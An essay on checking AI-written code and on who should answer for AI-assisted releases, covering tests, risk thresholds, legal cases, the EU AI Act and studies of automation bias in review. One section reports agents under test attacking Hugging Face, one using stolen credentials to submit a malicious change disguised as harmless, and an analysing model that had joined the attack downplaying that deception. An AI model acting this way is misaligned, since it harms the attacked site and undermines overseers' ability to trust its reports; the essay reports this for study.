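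Like a proof checker, a type checker reads code without running it. It rejects any program that, say, divides a customer's name by two. Its guarantee covers all inputs, but the properties it checks are usually modest. Teams can make it check stronger ones. If the shop's programmers give "list price" and "amount paid" different types, and declare that a refund must come from an amount paid, the checker will reject the agent's patch without running any tests. This works only if a person has drawn the distinction beforehand and the agent cannot remove it. Many languages also let a programmer switch off checking for a particular value, much like Lean's placeholder, so a reviewer should search for places where this has been done.

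With tests, the guarantee shrinks to the cases somebody tried. Suppose the hidden tests are $n$ refunds picked at random from the shop's records, and the patch goes wrong on a share $q$ of all refunds. The chance that it passes every test is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If 2% of refunds involve a discount code, a patch that gets all of those wrong still passes 50 random tests 36% of the time. The shop would need about 150 tests to reduce that to 5%. A single test that a person wrote for a refund with a discount code would catch the bug more reliably than all 150, provided the person knew what the customer was owed. If a script had copied the expected amounts from past refunds, those amounts would include the errors the shop was trying to fix.

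Hiding the tests helps prevent an agent from tailoring its code to them, which matters most for teams that ship code no person has read. This protection weakens if the agent can keep retrying against the tests, so hidden tests work best when they run once, at the end, on a machine the agent cannot access.

Tests that the agent writes are still useful because they catch crashes, slips and later changes that break something. But they are poor certificates of correctness, because any misreading of the request carries over into the tests. A person can fix much of this with little effort by reading the expected answers and ignoring the code. Anyone in the shop's accounts department would have spotted the mistake from four lines of the form "paid 40, list price 50, refund 50".

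No program can test whether code is easy to maintain or whether a new language model is safe to release, because nobody has a formal definition of either, and safety also depends on what people will do with the system later. A team can still identify parts of these goals that a program can enforce. For example, nobody can write a test for "handles money responsibly", but a payment system can refuse any refund larger than the sum the customer paid. That rule would have blocked the refund of 50 on an item bought for 40, whatever the agent and its reviewers had concluded about the patch.

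## Why should a person answer for a release?

A payment system that refuses any refund larger than the customer's payment needs no judgement while it runs, but someone at the shop had to choose that rule, and someone has to deal with the customers it wrongly refuses, such as one who is also owed postage. Whoever does those jobs owns the release. There are several arguments that the owner should be a person or an organisation and never the model, and they lead to different conclusions about how much the owner has to do.

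### How sure is sure enough?

No evidence makes a claim certain, so anyone who acts on a claim has to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the amount depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs far stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

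The same applies to a patch. Let $p$ be the chance that it is bad, $B$ the benefit of releasing a good patch and $L$ the loss from releasing a bad one. Releasing is worthwhile on average when $(1-p)B > pL$, which means

$$p<\frac{B}{B+L}.$$

Suppose the agent's record suggests that the chance of a bad patch, $p$, is 2%, and a good patch saves the shop 500 in staff time. If a bad patch would overpay customers by 5,000 in total, the shop can accept a risk of up to about 9%, so it should merge. If a bad patch would underpay customers, some of whom need the money, the manager might count the harm as 50,000. The limit then falls to about 1%, so the shop should hold the patch back. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, but the decision changes because the manager gives the loss more weight.

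Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. An agent could likewise report that about 2% of patches like this one fail, which leaves the choice open. If it reports "ready to merge" instead, it has already applied some limit on acceptable risk, and probably nobody at the shop knows what that limit is.

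The shop could also give the agent its values for $B$ and $L$ and let it apply the formula. This would work, but the manager who supplies the values would then be making the release decision in advance for every patch those values cover. So, by this argument, a person must set the standard but need not approve each patch. The argument is stronger for cases the manager did not foresee, such as a patch that gets refunds right but changes the figures the shop sends to the tax office.

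The customers bought from the shop, and the shop has to pay them what it owes. The shop's right to take a risk with their refunds comes from that obligation. A model might assess the risks better and treat customers more fairly than a hurried manager would, but that would not give it the same right.

### Evidence and authority

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, also distinguish evidence about an AI system from authority to use it. They oppose requiring engineers to explain a model's inner workings before anyone may use it in fields such as medicine, credit or criminal justice. They accept that such explanations are useful evidence, but even a complete one would not establish whether a particular use has limits, monitoring and somebody accountable for it.

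Konrad and colleagues' main comparison is with surgeons. Institutions rely on examinations, supervised practice, outcome records, malpractice liability and a procedure for withdrawing permission, and they don't need a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting the surgeon operate. A surgeon's permission covers a defined role, and Konrad and colleagues want permission for AI to be equally specific, because a model that does well on one task can do badly on a similar one. Each use would have its own "deployer of record", so a freely downloadable model could have thousands of deployers, each responsible for its own use.

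One proposal sets six conditions for a release: a defined area of use, checks that do not depend on the developer's word, monitoring, a named accountable actor, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A very accurate system with nobody accountable therefore scores 0, as does an unreliable system with a willing owner. An institution may consider releasing a system that scores 1 but is not obliged to release it.

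The weak point is that they measure accountability by whether the records identify a responsible party, so a name alone can pass. Their own table shows how little a name guarantees. They rate criminal justice high on accountability, since a named institution makes the decision, but low on checking, monitoring, appeals and withdrawal. They rate medicine high on accountability and low on monitoring, citing a review in which only 62 of 692 approved AI devices had documents that included a forward-looking study after release. Poor monitoring undermines accountability because an owner who never hears about failures can hardly answer for them.

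### What an owner has to be able to do

Answering for a release involves being able to refuse it, explain it, repair any damage it causes and suffer a penalty. Models do better on some of these than on others.

An AI agent can refuse to merge a patch, and a simple test can block one. The agent's refusal means little if the company's system reruns the agent until it approves the patch, but the same is true of a developer's objections when a manager overrules every one.

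A model can also produce an explanation, though perhaps not the true one. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often failed to reveal that they had used a hint. People also invent reasons after the fact, so models differ from them in degree. A larger problem is that a customer may complain a year later, after the shop has replaced the model and deleted the conversation. A company can keep records and still be there to explain them.

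The agent may repair the code within minutes, but it has no money to compensate anyone. The difference between an agent and a person is clearest with penalties. A court can fine a company and a bar association can suspend a lawyer, but switching off a model penalizes its owner, not the model. Punishment may be a crude way to improve behaviour, and retraining may change a model more reliably than a fine changes a person, but a company decides whether to retrain, so the pressure has to reach the company. The threat of a penalty also gives somebody a reason to check the work before release.

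None of this proves that only humans can be held responsible. Companies can own money, sign contracts and lose lawsuits because the law gave them those powers. Legislators could do the same for AI systems and require them to carry insurance. But developers would probably put their riskiest products behind entities with few assets, leaving injured people to claim against those entities. The case for a human or corporate owner therefore depends on present institutions, and the strongest argument for it is practical.

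A person should also answer for a release because otherwise everyone involved can shift the responsibility. Suppose the refund patch goes wrong. The model's developer can point to its advice that users check the output, the company that sells the coding agent can point to the shop's settings, the manager can point to the developer who wrote the task, and that developer can point to four passing tests. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

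In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a federal case in California, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, which worked it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong in some way. Each firm's lawyers could assume that the other's had checked them.

The law can hold several parties fully liable at once, so each can be fully responsible even when they divide the work. This helps the injured person afterwards but does less to prevent the error, because each party can still expect another to catch it. Naming an owner before the release gives one person the task of catching it, although this won't help if that person lacks the time or power to do so.

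### The grants that ChatGPT flagged

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, ran the process. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), with an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither official read the grant applications. The grants that ChatGPT said were related to DEI included ones for a whaling museum, an edition of ancient Roman laws and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house.

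In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), a federal trial judge in New York, ruled that the grant cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". The judge added that lawyers punished for filing AI-invented citations could have offered the same excuse. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

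The ruling on DOGE's powers bears more directly on signatures. Congress gave authority over these grants to the NEH's chair. The cancellation letters carried the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald, but DOGE staff drafted them, typed the signature and sent them. McMahon called the signature "a fig leaf". McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He emailed Fox asking to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". DOGE rejected the request. McDonald later testified that he had been the final decider, but could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

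McMahon found many of ChatGPT's classifications incoherent, but held that cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint was unlawful whether or not the classifications made sense. The decision comes from a trial court, and MTSU's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was not immediately clear whether anyone planned to appeal.

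The law firm Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) extends the lesson to any company that uses a language model in its decisions. The principle that people can't choose a tool and then blame it is broad enough to cover companies. But the limits on viewpoint discrimination at issue apply to the government, not to companies, so a customer or employee suing a company would need a different legal claim.

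The case also shows how much accountability depends on records. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which showed who had chosen the grants and how.

### The moral crumple zone

McDonald's position resembles one that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had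 little practice doing so. Public accounts focused more on their errors than on the system that had left them unprepared.

A serious objection to requiring a human signature on AI-assisted work is that it can move accountability away from the people who chose the workload. If a developer has to approve 40 patches in an eight-hour day, each gets 12 minutes, even with no other work. The company gains speed from the agent and somebody to blame when a patch fails.

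The best reply is to assign responsibility to whoever controls the decision. An owner should have the information needed to judge the work, enough time to use it, and the power to refuse without being punished for delay. If the developer lacks these, the manager who set the pace is the owner. McMahon reasoned similarly, looking past the name on the letters to the people who had made the decision.

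This reply is incomplete because control comes in degrees and the organisation usually holds the evidence about it. The court in New York had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. A developer dismissed for approving a bad patch may have no evidence that they had only 12 minutes to review it. An owner who can't get workload records is exposed to the problem Elish described.

### What a signature commits someone to

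Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every written motion. By presenting it, the lawyer certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer promises that someone has checked the arguments, but does not guarantee that the motion is correct.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known case in which nobody answered for a release. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT certified its own output by confirming that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a joint $5,000. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held both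 the mistake and the failure to correct it against the lawyers. The matter would have looked quite different, the judge added, if they had admitted the problem promptly.

Under the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. That fits the argument about $B$ and $L$. A lawyer can check a date from a court's own database less carefully than a precedent from a chatbot, but the lawyer signs for both.

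Scientific journals apply a similar idea to authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires each author to contribute substantially, help write or revise the text, approve the final version and be accountable for the work. Since 2023 it has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

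The rule is based on what happens after publication, not on whether a model can do an author's work. The medical editors describe accountability as making sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved. This requires less than understanding every step, and the physicists who vouched for the Yang–Mills theorem could probably do it. The drawback is that these journals won't publish a model's paper, however good it is, unless a person is willing to take responsibility for it.

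### A company or a named individual?

Many people who accept that a model can't own a release would hold the company responsible rather than an individual employee. A customer with a wrong refund wants the money and does not care which developer approved the release. The company can pay, and an employee often can't. A personal signature also creates a crumple zone, in which the employee takes the blame for the system's failure. Company liability would avoid this.

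This is right about compensation but works less well for prevention, because a company acts only through people, and a fine on the company may never reach anyone who could have stopped the release. A large company can also treat occasional fines as a running cost. Someone inside still needs the job of refusing a release, so a company may want to name an individual even when no law requires it.

Courts have not settled on whether to hold individual lawyers or their firms responsible. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. In *Lacey*, the court-appointed official who examined the brief found a collective failure, ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and imposed no penalty on the individual lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to motions without checking them. A federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded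 three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but did not sanction their firm, which had taken reasonable steps to prevent such conduct. The judge doubted that fines and embarrassment were enough, given how many similar cases there had already been.

The two decisions are compatible if responsibility depends on who could have prevented the error. In *Lacey*, the process shared by two firms included no check, while the Alabama firm had policies that its lawyers ignored. A company that names an individual owner but gives that person no workable process should expect to share the blame.

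### When the person is less accurate than the machine

Another objection is that human approval can make results worse. Suppose a machine passes 100 patches, of which 5 are bad. A reviewer blocks 3 of the bad ones but also blocks 10% of the good ones, or 9.5 on average. The reviewer reduces the number of correct release decisions from 95 to 88.5.

Counting outcomes equally is misleading, however, because blocking a good patch usually does less harm than releasing a bad one. The reviewer's vetoes are worthwhile when $3L > 9.5B$, which means the loss from a bad release must be more than about three times the benefit of a good one. In the shop's case $L$ was 5,000 and $B$ was 500, so the reviewer is worth having despite lowering accuracy, before counting wages. A reviewer probably isn't worth having for a change to the colour of a button. Experiments are needed to find out how many bad patches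 real reviewers catch.

The stronger reply is that a person can own a release without having a veto over every case. A manager can adopt a policy of letting the machine decide individual cases, measure how often its verdicts turn out wrong, keep the power to end the policy, and still answer for the results. But the errors have to be measured on the task the machine is being used for. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a complex management problem correctly.

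This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, an owner who stops looking at individual cases may lose the ability to recognise when the machine has started to fail, as the pilots did. Second, the law may encourage needless rejections. Sidley describes it as a red flag in the grants case that no human had ever rejected an AI rationale. ChatGPT's answers there were so bad that the lack of rejections suggested poor review. But if a checker is right 99% of the time, a batch of 50 verdicts has about a 60% chance of containing no errors, which would leave a careful reviewer with nothing to reject. An owner who fears a lawsuit might then overrule some sound verdicts just to have rejections on record, which would do the harm that the objection predicts.

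### What the EU requires

One of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers text that an AI system has generated or manipulated and that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose the AI's role unless a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Breaking the disclosure rule could cost up to 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

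The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a fairly demanding standard for review. They are not binding, but they show the authorities how the Commission interprets the law.

| What the publisher does | Does the duty to label fall away? |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows the subject examines the substance and checks the facts, and the publisher takes editorial responsibility | Yes |
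| An editor-in-chief with power to change or reject the text controls its substance, and the publisher takes editorial responsibility | Yes |
| A second AI system reviews and edits the text, and a person corrects the grammar | No |
| The publisher has an editorial policy, but nobody engages with the text | No |
| An AI system rewrites part of the text after the editor has signed off | No |

The last row deals with a problem software teams will recognise, which is that approval of one version gives little assurance about the next. The European Commission also asks publishers to make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

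Under the rule, text checked only by an automated fact-checker would still need a label, even if the fact-checker made fewer errors than a tired editor. This makes little sense on reliability alone, but it makes more sense if the label is there to tell readers whether anybody has examined the text and will answer for it. The Act still allows a publisher to skip the review if it labels the text. Readers cannot easily verify that an unlabelled article had a real review, so the rule depends heavily on enforcement.

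The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of medical devices. *Article 14* requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act also requires organisations using them to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, this answers part of Elish's objection. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Critics still worry that people treat human oversight as "a panacea", a complaint quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

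These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then. According to Legal 500, systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

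Before selling a high-risk system, a maker must also show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most standalone systems, the EU lets the maker do this assessment itself, without an outside body, on the condition that it answers for the result. Under *Article 47*, a maker that draws up the declaration of conformity assumes responsibility for compliance, and *Annex 5* requires the declaration to state that the maker issues it under its "sole responsibility". These rules establish whom a regulator can pursue, but they don't address NTIA's worry that companies assess themselves too leniently.

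A human signature may not take a system out of the high-risk class either. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance looks at how much a system influences employment decisions, even where a human formally has the final say. If managers approve whatever ranking of applicants the software produces, the employer could still be using a high-risk system and would then have to meet the duties that apply from December 2027.

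## Does human review catch what the machine missed?

Requiring a human signature catches the machine's errors only if the signer notices them. Researchers who study pilots and other operators of automated systems have long doubted that people will. They call the problem automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as both following wrong advice and overlooking faults that the machine did not flag.

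Researchers separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes by looking for people who had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes this approach. In the refund example, such a person would be a developer who expects a refund of 40, reads the agent's confident summary and approves 50.

### When the advice is wrong

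In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for naming the right diagnosis first.

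Only half of the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. But no group worked without AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared how the same radiologists performed with right and wrong advice. The experimenters made up a suggested rating for each of 50 mammograms and told 27 radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer errors and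 so do less harm in total, but each error might be harder to catch because readers would have less reason to be suspicious.

The effect also appears outside medicine. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and a chatbot, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Compared with the baseline, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right a share $a$ of the time, using it helps on average when

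$$25a > 15(1-a),$$

which means whenever $a$ is above 37.5%. So it is often sensible to defer to a machine, and a reviewer who always defers may have a good record for months. But sign-off is only useful in the cases where the machine is wrong, and in those cases the deferring reviewer adds nothing.

Shaw and Nave also tried to make people more careful. In an experiment with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether their answers were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised their rate of rejecting wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Both rates are below the 60% assumed in the earlier example of a reviewer who blocked three of five bad patches. People solving puzzles for small bonuses aren't professional reviewers, but professional reviewers seldom get immediate feedback,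 and a wrong refund might not come to light for months.

### When the reviewer knows the task

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when specialists did their own kind of work, as they did in all four studies that found none. Some of the reported bias may therefore come from people not trying very hard. But the radiologists were specialists reading mammograms, and even the most experienced got more than half the cases wrong when the advice was wrong.

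Some of the best evidence that review works comes from medical records. Software can now draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the appointment. According to *For the record*, a review of this technology, human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctor was at the appointment, so they can check the draft against their own knowledge of what happened. Omissions are harder to spot because there is no incorrect text to notice.

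*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives editing data for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A low figure could mean that the draft was good or that the doctor skimmed it, so a hospital can't use the amount of editing to measure how well its doctors review.

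A person can also make the result worse by rejecting good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors who had the model either didn't get the same answers out of it or didn't adopt them. Written cases favour the model, since somebody has already gathered the relevant facts.

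A reviewer therefore needs to know when to trust the machine, not just to be more suspicious in general. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible aid. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

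The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may spot those more easily than a mistake they would all make themselves. If three models made the same mistake, the light would be green.

### Looking where the AI points

The most direct experiment on code is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which 29 developers reviewed short programs containing planted faults. The experimenters assigned each developer one program with no help, one with a review written by ChatGPT, and one with a review that listed every planted fault and was presented as AI-generated. The 72 completed reviews took more than 50 hours in total.

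Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. With its help they found more minor faults than they did unaided, but no additional serious ones. They checked each comment against the code, so even a perfect list of issues saved them no time. But they mostly looked at the places the AI had pointed to and searched less elsewhere.

A person who starts from an AI review takes on some of its blind spots and is a less independent check. Today's models find far more than ChatGPT did in 2024, so there is less left for a person to find, but the person is also less likely to look for it. A team could get more from the same reviewer by having them read the code before the AI's comments.

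### A company where code tripled

Experiments last an hour or two, while companies review code for years and under pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mainly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, according to the company's own labels, AI accounted for about 90% of changes.

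| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, but the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Roughly, for every 100 changes the company used to make, 11 had no human review. It later made 310 changes in the same time, and about 99 of them had no human review.

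He and colleagues found that the company's quality figures barely moved. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out that quality suffered. Their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, and the company may have used AI for its safer changes. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

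The flat figures have two possible explanations. Human review may never have caught much, since about half of all changes were approved without comment even before the AI boom, in which case the company lost little by cutting back. Or more faults may have gone unnoticed because fewer people were looking, and a change is reversed only after someone notices a fault. Telling these apart would require counting faults another way, such as by carefully inspecting a random sample of old changes.

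The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so it isn't typical, but human review is also scarce in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 changes that agents had proposed to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so only about 16% had a recorded human reviewer. Some maintainers may have read changes without recording a review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author formally reviewed fewer than 30% of changes from operators of agent fleets. AI-written changes in general also received less review, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

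A widely quoted figure comes from a November 2026 survey by TestMu AI, which sells software-testing tools. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of teams admitted to merging AI-written code that they did not fully understand. The article gives no sample size, and TestMu AI benefits from alarming numbers. The figure also includes teams that did this only once, and many developers have approved a colleague's code without fully understanding it. In the survey, 29% of teams using a model judge shipped code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. The judge may have made people careless, or teams with more AI-written code than they could read may have been more likely to adopt one.

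### Reviewers who delegate to AI

Human reviewers may also delegate the reading to AI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

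The investigators found it difficult to spot-check the agents' work. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to understand without reading long stretches of the original transcripts. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, described the outputs as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" in a post quoted by Mother Jones.

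Another problem was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as their analyst. It had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysing agent to look again, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the attacker had the approval of other agents. The investigators saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

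METR says that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The realistic alternative was therefore a much smaller investigation, and the AI-assisted one was probably worth more, provided that readers know how it was done. METR's report describes the delegation at length, but a sign-off on a software change rarely records whether the signer read the code or an AI summary of it.

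Individual experts do the same on a smaller scale. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One confirmed an AI reviewer's point by asking Claude Code, another AI tool. Another thought an AI reviewer seemed correct but admitted to not checking all the code. The AI reviewers also impressed several experts by finding problems in code that a human reviewer would never have opened, so a review without AI would miss some of these.

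### From a policy to a working control

Auditors have long distinguished between how a control is designed and whether it works in practice. An article on the legal site Mondaq applies this distinction to AI, separating the stated control, the mechanism that makes it operate, and the evidence that it did. For example, "a person reviews every patch" is a stated control, and the company's workload, screens and incentives determine whether it operates.

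| Condition | What the shop's policy might state | What would make it work |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A developer reviews every patch | The daily load leaves enough time to read each one |
| Competence | The reviewer is an experienced engineer | The reviewer also knows what a customer with a discount code is owed |
| Access to evidence | The reviewer sees the patch | The reviewer also sees payment records and test results that did not pass through the agent |
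| Freedom to refuse | The reviewer may reject a patch | Rejection does not count against the reviewer, and nobody sends the patch on to someone more lenient |
| A record | The system logs approvals | The log shows what the reviewer opened, questioned and changed |

Lack of time is the first obstacle to human review. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational company, blamed the extra review burden on larger and more numerous changes, productivity pressure, and code authors who were careless with the AI-written code they submitted. Agents that ask permission for each step create the same problem on a smaller scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent do everything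 without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

More time is not enough on its own, though. Shaw and Nave found that wrong AI answers lowered accuracy with or without a time limit. In 31 of the file reports, the prompt gave the user too little information for extra time to help. For example, it asked for permission to run a set-up script without showing what the script would do.

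Developers who rely on AI for a long time can also lose some of their ability to evaluate and check its output, He and colleagues note. If so, a company that cuts back on careful review for two years can't expect to restore it at will.

A reviewer expected to clear several hundred items by the end of the day isn't really free to refuse, as the Mondaq article points out, and so takes the blame without having control. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Without a record, the owner can't tell whether a reviewer checked the work carefully or approved it automatically.

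### Reading a sample

A company that can't review every change carefully can carefully review a random sample. If 2% of changes have serious faults, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer who reads 150 has a 95% chance. So if the owner reads 150 and finds none, the true rate is probably below 2%. That result can help the owner decide whether to let an agent keep merging its own work.

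Reviewing a sample tells the owner very little about any particular change. If the shop merges 1,000 changes a month and 20 are faulty, a sample of 150 contains three of them on average, and the other 17 take effect. That may be acceptable if the shop can correct the damage later, as it can with a wrong refund, but not if a single fault could expose every customer's card details. Sampling is also poor at finding rare disasters. If one change in a thousand is catastrophic, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including one.

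The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every fault in the sample, and the experiments on automation bias make that doubtful. A reader who catches half of them would have a 78% chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 150 changes, and would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance. The reader would probably catch more faults by deciding what the code should do before seeing the agent's summary.

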